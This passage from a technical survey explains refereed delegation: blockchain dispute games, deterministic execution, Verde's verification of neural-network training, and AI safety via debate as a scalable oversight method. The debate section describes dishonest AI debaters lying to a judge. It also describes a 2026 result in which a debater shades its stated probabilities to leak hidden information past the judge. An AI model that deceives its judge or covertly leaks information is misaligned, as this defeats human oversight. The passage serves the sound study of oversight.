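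BoLD also drops the separate matches. Parties can challenge all false answers at once, and the contract keeps a timer for every claim, including the smaller claims created by bisection. A claim's timer runs only while nobody has posted a competing claim. The contract combines these timers to decide which of the original answers wins.

BoLD's guarantee assumes that the blockchain eventually processes every message, censorship stays within its limit and at least one honest party takes part. BoLD therefore limits how long an honest party has to spend in a dispute, but it doesn't solve the verifier's dilemma.

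The honest party also needs enough money to pay its fees until the attackers' deposits eventually cover them. If it runs out before then, it can't finish the dispute. These fees can grow in proportion to the number of false answers, whereas in a tournament they grow only with the logarithm of that number.

Hashing the whole history of a run of $2^{55}$ steps would take more than a year at a billion configurations per second. BoLD can instead compare $2^{30}$ configurations, spaced $2^{25}$ steps apart, and hash the steps in between only for the stretch in dispute. The designers found that narrowing the dispute over three levels works in practice. Each level requires new deposits, and the honest side may have to spend in proportion to the attackers. Alvarez and colleagues say that realistic settings can force the attackers to spend ten times as much as the honest side.

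Adding levels doesn't extend BoLD's time limit, but it can greatly prolong a Cartesi tournament. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that an attacker could make a two-level tournament last 16 weeks with eight false answers at each stage. The comparison comes from Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum and competes with Cartesi. It relies on Offchain Labs' reconstruction of Cartesi's design because the original paper gave too little detail.

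*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) offers a compromise between speed and the money an honest party needs in advance. Its protocol opens disputes in batches that typically double in size, and the winnings from each batch pay for the next. An honest party with a fixed deposit could face 1,000 challengers in ten rounds, starting with one dispute and reaching up to 512 at once.

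## Disputes over real programs, from Windows executables to neural networks, 2011 to 2025

A referee can settle a dispute about a step only if the step has a single right outcome. Every step of a Turing machine does, but a step of ordinary software may not. Two honest servers can run the same program on the same data and get the same answer, even though their memory contents differ for most of the run.

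Suppose a program requests extra memory, and the operating system places it at address 5,000 on one server and at 9,000 on the other. The program keeps the address for the rest of the run so that it can find the memory again. The address doesn't affect the answer, but it does change the Merkle root, so the servers' digests differ from then on. If one server later lies about the answer, binary search leads the referee to the memory request instead of the lie. Both addresses are valid, so the referee can't tell which server is honest.

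### What makes honest servers differ

The request for memory is a system call, in which a program asks the operating system to do something for it. *State of the Art Report* notes that the 2011 protocol needs deterministic versions of such calls, including malloc() and free(), which reserve and release memory. A deterministic malloc() picks addresses by a fixed rule, so every server gets the same ones. Anything a program reads from files or networks must also be part of the input that all servers share.

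Clocks cause similar trouble because programs on Intel processors can read a timestamp counter whose value differs from run to run. brink.dev (2026) describes bedrock, a deterministic hypervisor (a program that runs whole operating systems inside virtual machines). Bedrock has to hide the real counter from the guest system and emulate time.

A program's threads often run at the same time on different processor cores. If two threads add entries to the same list, the order depends on which thread adds its entry first. Bedrock gives each virtual machine only one processor, so its threads take turns. The hypervisor then only has to make them switch at the same points in every run, but the program can't use other cores to run faster.

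Bedrock's design doesn't consider security. This is a problem where strangers can submit jobs and servers pay deposits, because someone could make an honest server lose its deposit by writing a program that behaves differently on each server. *Deterministic Client* (Yedidia, Ramseyer and Mazières, 2025) handles untrusted programs by checking their machine code with a simple verifier. The verifier guarantees that the code will behave deterministically, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. The system supports x86-64 and Arm64, the two main processor families.

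### Quin, a prototype for Windows programs

Canetti and colleagues adapted their protocol to the x86 instruction set, which most Windows computers use, and built the prototype Quin to run it. Davenport's notes on their March 2011 talk give the translation from Turing machines:

| Turing machine | Quin |
|---|---|
| Control state and head position | Processor registers |
| Tape | Stack and heap memory |
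| One transition | One instruction |

Registers are the small set of storage locations inside the processor, one of which holds the address of the next instruction. The stack and the heap are the two areas of memory where a running program keeps its data. A digest of the registers and the Merkle root of the memory therefore commits a server to the program's whole state.

For example, an instruction might add the value in register EAX to the memory word whose address is in register EBX. A server opens the agreed digest to show that EAX holds 5, EBX holds 1,000 and the word at address 1,000 is 37. The referee checks the Merkle path for that word, replaces 37 with 42 and computes the new root. It then updates the registers, including the address of the next instruction, and compares the new digest with the two the servers sent.

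To answer a query about step 500 million, a server has to stop the program after exactly that many instructions. Canetti and colleagues cite Pin and DynInst, two tools that can insert code into a compiled program to count its instructions and halt it at a chosen one. They also cite PyEmu, an x86 emulator written in Python. A referee can use an emulator to execute one instruction on the values it has received without running the rest of the program.

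Real instructions are less uniform than the transitions of a Turing machine. A single x86 instruction with a repeat prefix can copy a block of memory of any length, so a referee who had to execute all of it at once might need thousands of Merkle paths. Counting each repetition as a separate step keeps the check small. System calls are harder to check because a single call can trigger a lot of work inside Windows, which the referee can't emulate.

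The prototype ran on live cloud servers, and *Refereed delegation of computation* describes it as practical and efficient for both the servers and the client. In the March talk, the prototype's designers gave an overhead factor of 7. For a naive determinant program, the factor was 188 for a matrix of size 10 and 7 for size 12. Davenport also recorded that the tool that runs the program has large overheads of its own.

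The drop from 188 to 7 suggests that much of the slowdown on the smaller matrix came from a fixed startup time. The naive method adds up $n!$ products, which is 3.6 million for size 10 and 479 million for size 12, so the larger job takes about 132 times as long. If Quin adds a fixed startup time and also slows every instruction by the same factor, the two measurements imply that this factor is about 5.6 and that startup takes as long as about 182 ordinary runs of the smaller job. Two measurements can't confirm this model, but if it holds, the slowdown on long programs, which are the ones worth delegating, is below 6.

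The designers said the protocol works for essentially any sequential program. The genome job runs on a hundred computers at once, so its owner would first have to split it into sequential parts and fix the order in which they exchange data.

### One trace for different software

Servers that must match at every instruction have to run the same compiled program, including its bugs. Ye and colleagues removed this requirement for Ethereum in Specular (2022) by defining the trace at a higher level. The steps in this trace are the instructions of the Ethereum Virtual Machine, the abstract computer for which people write smart contracts, plus a few steps that open and close transactions and blocks. Any software that follows the Ethereum specification produces the same trace, however it uses its own memory. They adapted two Ethereum programs by changing only 99 lines of Geth and 148 of Erigon. A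 server running one can therefore dispute the result of a server running the other, and a bug in Geth does no harm if an honest server runs Erigon. The referee's own code for checking a step must still be correct. The approach also took little work because Ethereum already had several independently written programs, which most software does not.

Floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle fractions, can also make servers' results differ. Two leading blockchain systems, Arbitrum Nitro and Optimism, avoid the problem by removing floating-point instructions from the machine on which disputes run. The problem is harder to avoid with neural networks, because most of their computation is floating-point addition and multiplication.

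### From instructions to training steps

The Agatha system (2021) used a smart contract to settle disputes about inference, which means running a trained neural network. In February 2025, Arun and colleagues presented Verde, a protocol for disputes about training as well as inference, and RepOps, a library that makes different graphics processors (GPUs) produce identical results.

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In each training step, a forward pass computes the network's output on some examples, a backward pass computes how much each weight contributed to the error, and an optimizer changes the weights accordingly. Adam, a common optimizer, stores two more numbers for every weight. Arun and colleagues treat the weights and the optimizer's numbers as the state of a machine, and each training step as a transition from one state to the next.

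The state of Llama-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, takes up 32 gigabytes in the 32-bit format FP32, or 96 gigabytes with the values the Adam optimizer stores. Hashing all of it takes about 15 seconds on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. Hashing the state after every step of an 8,000-step training run would therefore take 33 hours, while hashing it only 20 times would take five minutes.

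Verde therefore has the referee compare only a few checkpoints in each round. The servers then rerun the disputed stretch with checkpoints closer together, until it contains a single training step. With 20 checkpoints per round, the search through 8,000 steps goes as follows:

| Round | Steps in dispute | Steps between checkpoints | Steps each server reruns first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 400 | 0 |
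| 2 | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Each server reruns 420 steps and then, in the next phase, the disputed step, for a total of 5.3% of the training run. With 100 checkpoints, it reruns one stretch of 80 steps and then the disputed step, or about 1% of the run.

Storage limits how many checkpoints a server can save. Twenty copies of Llama-8B's weights alone take up 640 gigabytes. To resume training with Adam from a checkpoint, a server also needs the optimizer's state, which triples the total.

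Arun and colleagues describe the result as the first training step at which the runs diverge, but as with Quin, it may be a later step. This doesn't affect the verdict.

### From a training step to one operator

The referee could now rerun the disputed step, but it would have to download a checkpoint of many gigabytes and have even more memory than that. Verde uses the structure of the step to narrow the dispute further.

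A training step consists of operators, such as matrix multiplication, that take in arrays of numbers called tensors and produce new ones. The operators and the connections between them form a graph. Verde's graph covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer's update, and all parties list its nodes in the same order, so that each node comes after those that supply its inputs. For every node, a server records:

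- the operator and its settings,
- the nodes that supply its inputs and receive its outputs,
- a hash of each input tensor, and
- a hash of each output tensor.

Each server reruns the disputed step, hashes the record of every node and sends the referee the list of hashes. For a graph of 10,000 nodes, a list of 32-byte hashes is 320 kilobytes. The referee finds the first entry where the lists differ and asks both servers for their full records of that node.

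### The three cases the referee decides

A network with one weight is enough to show how the referee uses these records. It predicts a number by multiplying the input by the weight. Suppose the weight is 2, the input is 3 and the correct output is 5. The error to be reduced is the square of the difference between prediction and correct output, and the optimizer subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from the weight. One training step has four nodes:

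| Node | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Weight 2, input 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Compare | Prediction 6, correct output 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Gradient | Difference 1, input 3 | 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 |
| Update | Weight 2, gradient 6 | 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.4 |

A cheating server wants the new weight to be 1.7. It can get there by lying in any of four ways:

| False claim | What differs between the records | How the referee refutes it |
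|---|---|---|
| The update multiplies the gradient by 0.05 | The operator's settings | Checks the client's description of the model |
| The old weight in the update was 2.3 | An input from the starting checkpoint | Asks for a Merkle proof that the checkpoint contains it |
| The gradient in the update was 3, although the gradient node produced 6 | An input from another node | Opens the record of the gradient node |
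| The gradient node produced 3 | An output | Computes 2 × 1 × 3 |

These rows cover Verde's three cases. In the first, the servers disagree about the graph's structure, meaning an operator, its settings or its connections. The referee knows which model the client asked for, so it doesn't have to compute anything.

In the second case, the servers disagree about an input. If the input comes from the starting checkpoint, only the true one has a valid Merkle proof, since both servers have accepted that checkpoint's hash. If it comes from an earlier node, both servers have also accepted that node's record, because the disputed node is the first whose records differ. The accepted record contains the hash of the true output, so the referee only has to look it up.

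In the third case, the structure and the inputs match but the outputs differ. The referee has to run an operator only in this case. It gets the input tensors from a server, checks them against the agreed hashes, runs the operator and compares the hash of the result with the two servers' claims.

Running one operator takes about a hundredth of the computation and communication needed for the whole step. The largest operator in most language models is a matrix multiplication in the attention layer, where the model relates the words of a text to one another. The referee can split it into products of a matrix and a single vector that each need only tens of megabytes of memory. If this is still too much, the servers can break the operator into smaller ones and continue the search.

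### Why a server can't change its story

Verde has two searches, and a server might try to give answers in the second that are inconsistent with its answers in the first. If a checkpoint's hash covered only the weights and the optimizer's numbers, a cheating server could send the hash of a false state during the first search, then send the same list of nodes as the honest server during the second. The lists would match everywhere, so the referee would have no operator to test.

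Verde prevents this by making each checkpoint's hash the root of a Merkle tree, whose leaves are the hashed records of all the nodes in the training step that produced the checkpoint. A server has therefore committed to its whole list of nodes before the referee asks for it. The referee rebuilds the tree from the list and rejects the server if the root doesn't match the earlier hash. Since the two servers sent different roots for the end of the disputed step, two lists that pass this test must differ somewhere.

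The records also contain the hashes of the updated weights, so the root commits the server to its new state, and the referee can use the same tree to check inputs from the starting checkpoint. But to make a checkpoint, a server has to hash all the tensors in that training step, including intermediate results it would otherwise discard.

### Fixing the order of additions

All of this assumes that honest servers get identical numbers, which GPUs do not guarantee. Computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, FP32 cannot represent odd whole numbers above 16,777,216. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 after rounding, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 16,777,218.

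A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums. The split depends on the number of cores, the size of the memory and the arrangement of the data in memory. Two GPUs can therefore both follow the IEEE-754 standard for floating-point arithmetic and still get different totals. A difference in the last digit changes the hash. If the referee's hardware happens to add in the cheating server's order, the honest server loses the dispute.

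RepOps fixes the order wherever it affects the result. In a matrix multiplication, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the product is

$$C_{ij} = A_{i1}B_{1j} + A_{i2}B_{2j} + \cdots + A_{iK}B_{Kj}.$$

RepOps adds the terms of each entry in a matrix product strictly from left to right. The entries are independent, so the GPU can compute them in any order or at the same time. The product of two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices has about a million entries, which leaves plenty of parallel work. The product of two 256 by 256 matrices has only 65,536, and the operation takes about three times as long as the ordinary version.

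The library also has its own versions of functions such as exp and tanh, because the standard versions can give different results on different chips. For random numbers, it uses the deterministic generators built into existing software. Arun and colleagues credit Microsoft's RepDL (2023) as the first open-source library to get reproducible results by controlling the order of operations. They extended the approach to current language models.

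### What reproducibility costs

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, running on Nvidia's optimised code. The table shows how much longer RepOps took. DistilBERT is a small language model with 66 million weights.

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
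| Llama-1B | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

The figure for fine-tuning Llama-8B comes from a method called LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The GPUs didn't have enough memory to train the whole model in FP32.

DistilBERT gives the GPU less parallel work, and it uses several operators that the designers hadn't optimised. Llama-1B does much better on the A100, which has more memory and moves data faster than the T4. The overhead is higher for Llama-8B than for Llama-1B, even on an A100 with twice the memory, so it doesn't always fall as models grow.

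For large matrix multiplications alone, the benchmarks show about 35% extra time on the T4 and 60% to 70% on another GPU, the RTX 3090. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of less than 30%.

The comparison also leaves out a large source of overhead. Both sides use FP32, but developers commonly train and run models in 16-bit formats, which save memory and computing time. RepOps supports only FP32, because fewer GPUs follow the IEEE-754 standard for 16-bit numbers. A customer who would normally use 16 bits therefore needs extra memory and computing time for FP32, on top of the overhead in the table.

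RepOps guarantees identical results only if each server runs the program on a single GPU. Large models need many GPUs, which repeatedly combine partial results over a network, and the order of these combinations would also have to be fixed. Arun and colleagues expect the same principle to apply but left the design to later work. They tested only Nvidia GPUs.

A smart contract would have further trouble acting as Verde's referee, because the Ethereum Virtual Machine has no floating-point instructions. The contract would have to emulate each floating-point operation with integer arithmetic.

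### Rounding differences away, or allowing them

In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed another way to make training reproducible. As Arun and colleagues describe it, each server computes in 64-bit precision and rounds the results to 32 bits. Results from two GPUs may differ in the last of the 64 bits, but rounding usually removes the difference.

Rounding fails to make different GPUs agree when the exact result lies very close to the boundary between two 32-bit numbers. If they rounded to whole numbers, for example, one GPU might get 2.4999999 and round it to 2, while another gets 2.5000001 and rounds it to 3. The first server therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and anyone who repeats the computation follows the record.

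This took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training for a 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2, compared with about 1.7 times for RepOps on Llama-1B. The comparison is rough because the models differ. The record of rounding decisions takes 18 megabytes per training step, or 144 gigabytes for 8,000 steps. Arun and colleagues also object that nothing guarantees the differences will stay small enough for rounding to remove them. They add that higher precision is a poor fit for the 16-bit formats common in practice, although their own library doesn't yet support those formats either.

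A referee could also accept small differences and reject only large ones. Comparing hashes wouldn't work for this, because nearly equal numbers have unrelated hashes. The servers would have to send the numbers themselves or find another way to compare them. The search would also no longer guarantee that both servers begin the disputed step in the same state.

A tolerance also lets a server cheat. If the referee accepts an error of one part in a million in each training step, a server that pushes a weight in the same direction at all 8,000 steps can change it by 0.8% without exceeding the limit. The referee can use a tighter limit if it tests every operator on inputs that both servers accept, because honest servers then differ only by the rounding within that operator. Small errors can still add up over a long training run, so a tolerance is easier to justify for a single forward pass.

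### Verde compared with cryptographic proofs

Refereed delegation requires at least two servers to run the whole job, each with the overhead of RepOps. Training Llama-1B on two servers with the 40-gigabyte A100 therefore takes 2 × 1.67, or about 3.3, times as much GPU time as an ordinary run. In the benchmark with the highest overhead, training the same model on the T4, the factor is about 9.5. A dispute with 20 checkpoints adds roughly another 5%.

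If the ordinary training run costs $100, running it on two servers with RepOps would cost about $330 on the A100 or $950 on the T4, before any profit for the operators. A proof would cost at least 10,000 times as much as the ordinary run, or at least $1 million. If each training step takes 15 minutes to prove, the figure Arun and colleagues cite, proving 8,000 steps one after another would take 83 days.

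In 2026, *Game of Coding* gave a limit of about 100 million gates for a single proving server. Multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices would exceed this limit, because it takes more than a billion multiplications, each of which needs many gates. If proofs have an overhead factor of 10,000, that overhead would have to fall by a factor of about 1,000 to match refereed delegation on the T4 and about 3,000 on the A100.

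A customer may still prefer a proof, because it needs no honest server. A customer using Verde has to find independent servers, and two companies that rent machines in the same data centre may not be independent enough. A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the claim is true, can also keep the model's weights secret from whoever checks it.

Some methods require less computation than Verde but give weaker guarantees. In Proof-of-Learning (2021), a single server saves checkpoints, and the verifier reruns only the stretches where the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest training changes them gradually. Proof-of-Training-Data checks whether the model at each checkpoint has memorised the examples it has just seen. Neither method needs a second server to repeat the job, but a server can pass such tests without having trained the model as it claims. Researchers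 have demonstrated many practical attacks, and Arun and colleagues consider the methods suitable at most for low-value jobs.

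## AI debate with a human or model as referee, 2018 to 2023

Verde's referee can settle a dispute because every step of a training run has one right result, which a computer can calculate. Many questions people ask AI systems, such as whether a contract clause is fair, depend on judgement instead. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue about such questions before a human judge, as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to assess directly.

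The basic game works as follows:

1. Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. That debater wins and the other loses. Training adjusts both to win more often.

A debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments, so the judge hears only the arguments on that path. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday, and one debater says Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather. A debater who changes its answer, for example from Alaska to Hawaii, loses.

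People judge debates only during training, and afterwards a system can answer without a debate. To save human time, Irving and colleagues also suggested training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most debates. For their experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker language models in place of human judges.

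### From servers to debaters

The parts of a debate correspond closely to those of refereed delegation:

| Refereed delegation | Debate |
|---|---|
| Referee | Judge |
| Server | Debater |
| Execution trace | Full argument for an answer |
| Single step | Claim that the judge can check alone |

Irving and colleagues also used halving. To settle how many primes there are below some large number, one debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong. The other debater picks a half with a wrong count, and they repeat the process until the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For numbers below $10^{100}$, this takes 333 halvings.

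Their main theorem concerns a judge limited to polynomial time. If the debaters play perfectly and may make polynomially many statements, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. The proof uses a textbook fact, that the answer to any such problem is yes exactly when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

for some polynomial-time test $H$. Here $q$ is the question, the $x_i$ are the debaters' statements and $H$ is the judge's verdict. The formula means that the first debater has an opening statement such that, whatever the second replies, the first has a further statement, and so on until the judge says yes. Feige and colleagues had reached the same class in 1988 with provers who play a board game.

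In debate, unlike in the older models, everyone sees every statement. This limits debate to problems in PSPACE, whereas a referee who questions the provers privately can decide problems in EXP. But because the judge has no secrets to protect, anyone can check the verdict against the transcript.

*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on work at OpenAI in 2019, added cross-examination to debate. Separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing each other's conversations. This extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose yes answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. The EXP limit doesn't apply because the separate copies lack perfect recall.

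The 2018 analysis also differs in giving the honest debater unlimited computing power. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes below $10^{100}$ takes about $10^{50}$ steps. A debater that can't do this much work can't state the true total or tell which half of a false claim to attack. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an honest system could win on a real computer. The refereed games of 1988 to 1997 had the same problem, which the 2011 model fixed by limiting the honest server's running time.

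### A test with six pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak for such debates, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. As the judge, they used a neural network trained to recognise a digit from six of its non-black pixels, chosen at random, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the whole image, claimed different digits, and took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had six. They could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't falsify them, just as a server can't falsify a memory cell when it opens a Merkle root.

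The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge was 48.2% accurate when the pixels were random, and the honest debater won 85.2% of the debates. Both win rates count the liar as the winner if any of the nine false digits would have fooled the judge.

The liar had to name its digit at the start. When this rule was dropped and the liar could win on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Committing to a claim early made lying harder in this experiment, as it does in refereed delegation.

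The experiment shows that the honest debater had an advantage in this game when both sides played well. It doesn't show that training makes debaters honest, because the experimenters decided in advance who would lie, and both debaters chose their pixels by searching through possible games with full access to the judge.

### Programs that ask people questions

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) limit the honest debater's computing power. They describe the task as a program $M$ that can ask an oracle $\mathcal{O}$ yes-or-no questions. The program can be a plan in ordinary language. The oracle is a black box that answers each question in one step, and it stands for human judgement and other outside information, such as search results.

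When a debater consults the oracle, it uses what it learned in training to predict what people would say. The judge instead asks real people, so the human work in a debate depends only on how many questions the judge asks.

A $(P, V, q)$-debate protocol has honest debaters that run in time $P$ and a judge that runs in time $V$ and asks $q$ questions. Debater A argues for yes and debater B for no. For two constants with $c > 1/2 > s$, the protocol must satisfy two conditions:

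- If the right answer is yes, an honest A wins with probability at least $c$, whatever B does.
- If the right answer is no, A wins with probability at most $s$ against an honest B, whatever A does.

The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power. A protocol is doubly efficient if $P$ is polynomial in the length of the input, $V$ is at most linear in the length of the input and of a question, and $q$ grows more slowly than the input or, ideally, stays constant.

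Irving and colleagues had based their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and said that only experiments could show where this holds. The new definition turns the claim into a property that one can prove for a particular protocol.

### Ten halvings and one question

Suppose first that everybody would answer a given question the same way. The protocol then runs as follows:

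1. A claims that the program, run for $T$ steps, ends in a configuration whose output is yes.
2. A states the configuration halfway through.
3. B says which half is false.
4. They repeat this on the chosen half until one step is left.
5. The judge checks that step, asking a person if it calls for judgement. A wins if the step is correct, and B wins if it isn't.

(The published listing swaps the two halves in step 4, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof uses the rule given here.) Only A makes claims about the computation, so the search is closer to Truebit's game between a Solver and a Challenger than to the 2011 search with two sets of digests.

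For example, a lease might have 1,024 clauses and pass if at most 37 are unfair to the tenant. The program checks each clause in order and keeps a running count of the unfair ones. The true final count is 38, but A claims 37 because it has treated clause 700 as fair.

| Halving | Clauses counted | A's count | True count | Clauses left in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 20 | 20 | 513–1,024 |
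| 2 | 768 | 28 | 29 | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | 25 | 25 | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | 26 | 27 | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | 26 | 26 | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | 26 | 26 | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | 26 | 26 | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | 26 | 27 | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | 26 | 26 | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | 26 | 26 | 700 |

A has now claimed that the count of unfair clauses was 26 both before and after clause 700, which implies that clause 700 is fair. The judge asks a person, who says it is unfair, and A loses. Reviewing the whole lease at five minutes per clause would take a person about 85 hours, while the debate takes five minutes of that person's time. A lease with a million clauses would need 20 halvings but still only one question to a person.

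A can steer the search by lying about other counts, but as with the primes, if a claim is false, at least one of its halves is also false, and an honest B can choose that half. If A is honest, every step is correct and B loses wherever the search ends.

For a program that takes $T$ steps and uses memory $S$, the theorem gives these bounds:

| | Halving | With cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Time for an honest debater | $O(T \log T)$ | $O(T \log T)$ |
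| Time for the judge | $O(S \log T)$ | $O(l \log T)$ |
| Questions to people | $O(1)$ | $O(1)$ |

Here $l$ is the length of a question to the oracle. An honest A runs the program once, and an honest B reruns fewer than $2T$ steps in total. The extra factor of $\log T$ comes from tracking the machine's position.

The judge's time depends on $S$ because A states whole configurations instead of digests. For the lease, a configuration is just a count and a clause number. For a program with a large memory, digests would be much shorter, but they would not stop a debater with unlimited computing power from cheating.

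Cross-examination removes the dependence on $S$ without hashing. A writes out the whole argument, B points to a step, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier entries it uses. In the example, A would list all its counts and B would name clause 700 directly, without halving. This requires A to fix the argument before B chooses a step.

*Refereed Learning* describes a similar way to reduce oracle queries when a verifier has two provers and a deterministic oracle. The verifier asks both provers every question and consults the oracle only the first time they disagree. The oracle's answer identifies which prover to trust from then on.

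A debater can also propose the solution, as when someone asks for a plan and a justification. The same protocols then apply to the program that checks the solution. In every case, though, somebody must be able to write out the full argument in steps that people could judge, even if they will judge only one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025) point out that for software, this means documenting in detail how and why every part of the code works. The 2018 game avoids this by letting debaters expand only the disputed part of an argument, but a dishonest debater can then break an easy question into claims so hard that nobody can find the false one.

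### When people give different answers

People often disagree about whether a clause is fair. In the conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) treat each answer as coming from a randomly chosen person, so the program's output is also random. The output is yes with probability above 2/3 if the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 if the right answer is no.

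Halving no longer works, as Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018. Suppose people split evenly on whether each of ten clauses in the lease is fair, and A records all ten as fair. Each entry is plausible on its own, so the judge can't call any of them false. But if a randomly chosen person judged each clause, all ten would come out fair in only one of 1,024 reviews on average.

The new protocol prevents A from choosing the random outcomes. The debaters go through the program one step at a time:

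1. A states $\hat p_t$, the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
2. A asks a separate copy of B for a random number between 0 and 1, and B asks a separate copy of A for another. They add the two numbers and keep the fractional part, $z_t$.
3. The next bit is 1 if $z_t \leq \hat p_t$, and 0 otherwise.
4. B can stop the debate if it thinks $\hat p_t$ is wrong. If the step is a question for people, the judge then puts it to a large sample, and A loses if the share who answer yes is too far from $\hat p_t$.
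5. If B never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict.

If A says half of all people would answer yes and the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.85, their sum has fractional part $z_t = 0.47$, which is below 0.5, so the bit is 1. As long as one debater picks its number at random, $z_t$ is random too.

Polls have sampling errors, so the judge must tolerate small differences, which can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires the program to be $K$-Lipschitz, which means that if the probability of each answer changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final output changes by less than $K\delta$.

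Some questions fail this test badly, such as whether a count is odd or even. Suppose 1,024 people each answer yes or no, and each answer has a 1% chance of being recorded wrongly. The errors will hardly change the share of yes answers, but they make the recorded number of yes answers almost exactly as likely to be odd as even.

For a $K$-Lipschitz program, honest debaters need time $O(K^2 T \log T)$, and the judge needs time $O(K^2 + l \log T)$ and asks $O(K^2)$ questions. The debater with the right answer wins with probability at least 3/5. The proof treats A's stated probabilities as a second oracle. Either they are all within $1/d$ of the truth, where $d$ is about $150K$, or B very probably notices an error and the poll confirms it. In the first case, the output's probability changes by less than $K/d$, or at most 1/150. Allowing for unlucky samples as well, a probability of 2/3 falls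 to about 0.63, which is still above 3/5.

The number of questions doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it is enormous. The judge's sample has size

$$r = 192\,d^2 \ln 100,$$

which is about 20 million answers for $K = 1$. With that many answers, people could go through the entire lease more than 19,000 times. At these constants, the protocol saves human work only on arguments with more than 20 million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in the proof checker Lean, with different constants. But even telling a 75% majority from a 74% majority takes thousands of answers, so any version that needs precise probabilities will be expensive. Winning 60% of the time is not enough either. To raise this to 99%, the judge would have to take the majority verdict of about 130 debates.

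The tolerance for small errors gives debaters some freedom in their answers even when the verdict is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can shade its stated probabilities slightly, still win, and thereby reveal information about an unrelated matter. The amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for shading that persists over several rounds, which limits this strategy but requires extra work from the judge.

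### Why a step can be a human answer

Halving still works when a step is a human answer because the judge only needs to know the state before the step, the claimed state after it, and what a person says when asked. Sum-check and the layered protocols for circuits need a formula for every step, because they evaluate it at field elements that correspond to no real input. Nobody has such a formula for a tenant's sense of fairness, and a person can't judge a clause whose letters have been replaced by random numbers modulo a prime. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the PSPACE theorem for debate relativises, while the one for a single prover does not. A result relativises if it still holds when programs can consult any black box.

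Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. Training two copies of the same model against each other gives them equal ability but doesn't guarantee that either will be truthful. To avoid needing a second debater, they give single-prover protocols for two special cases. In one, the program is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change, so the verifier can rely on spot checks. In the other, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, as when it encodes a database.

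The lease review is not robust, because one answer can decide whether the count is 37 or 38. An earlier result that Chen and colleagues cite rules out an efficient single-prover protocol that works for all such programs. With two debaters, one question is enough if people's answers are deterministic.

### Descent or resemblance

The early papers on debate don't suggest that it descended directly from refereed delegation, though the two are very similar. Irving and colleagues write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification, a method in which a person answers a hard question by putting simpler ones to copies of an AI system. They also drew on game-playing programs that improve by playing against themselves. They cite a textbook by Sipser for the PSPACE theorem, but they don't cite the work on refereed games from 1988 to 1997 or the 2011 protocols. Barnes and colleagues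 trace cross-examination to a conversation and also connect their work to amplification.

In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the single-prover protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum inspired their model. That protocol belongs to a different branch of delegation theory from refereed delegation. They also discuss Feige and Kilian's games, but note that these depend on algebraic methods that don't relativise. They describe halving as an idea from many classical proofs about PSPACE. In the 2024 version, they add that their deterministic results are closely related to classical ones. Neither version cites Canetti, Riva and Rothblum.

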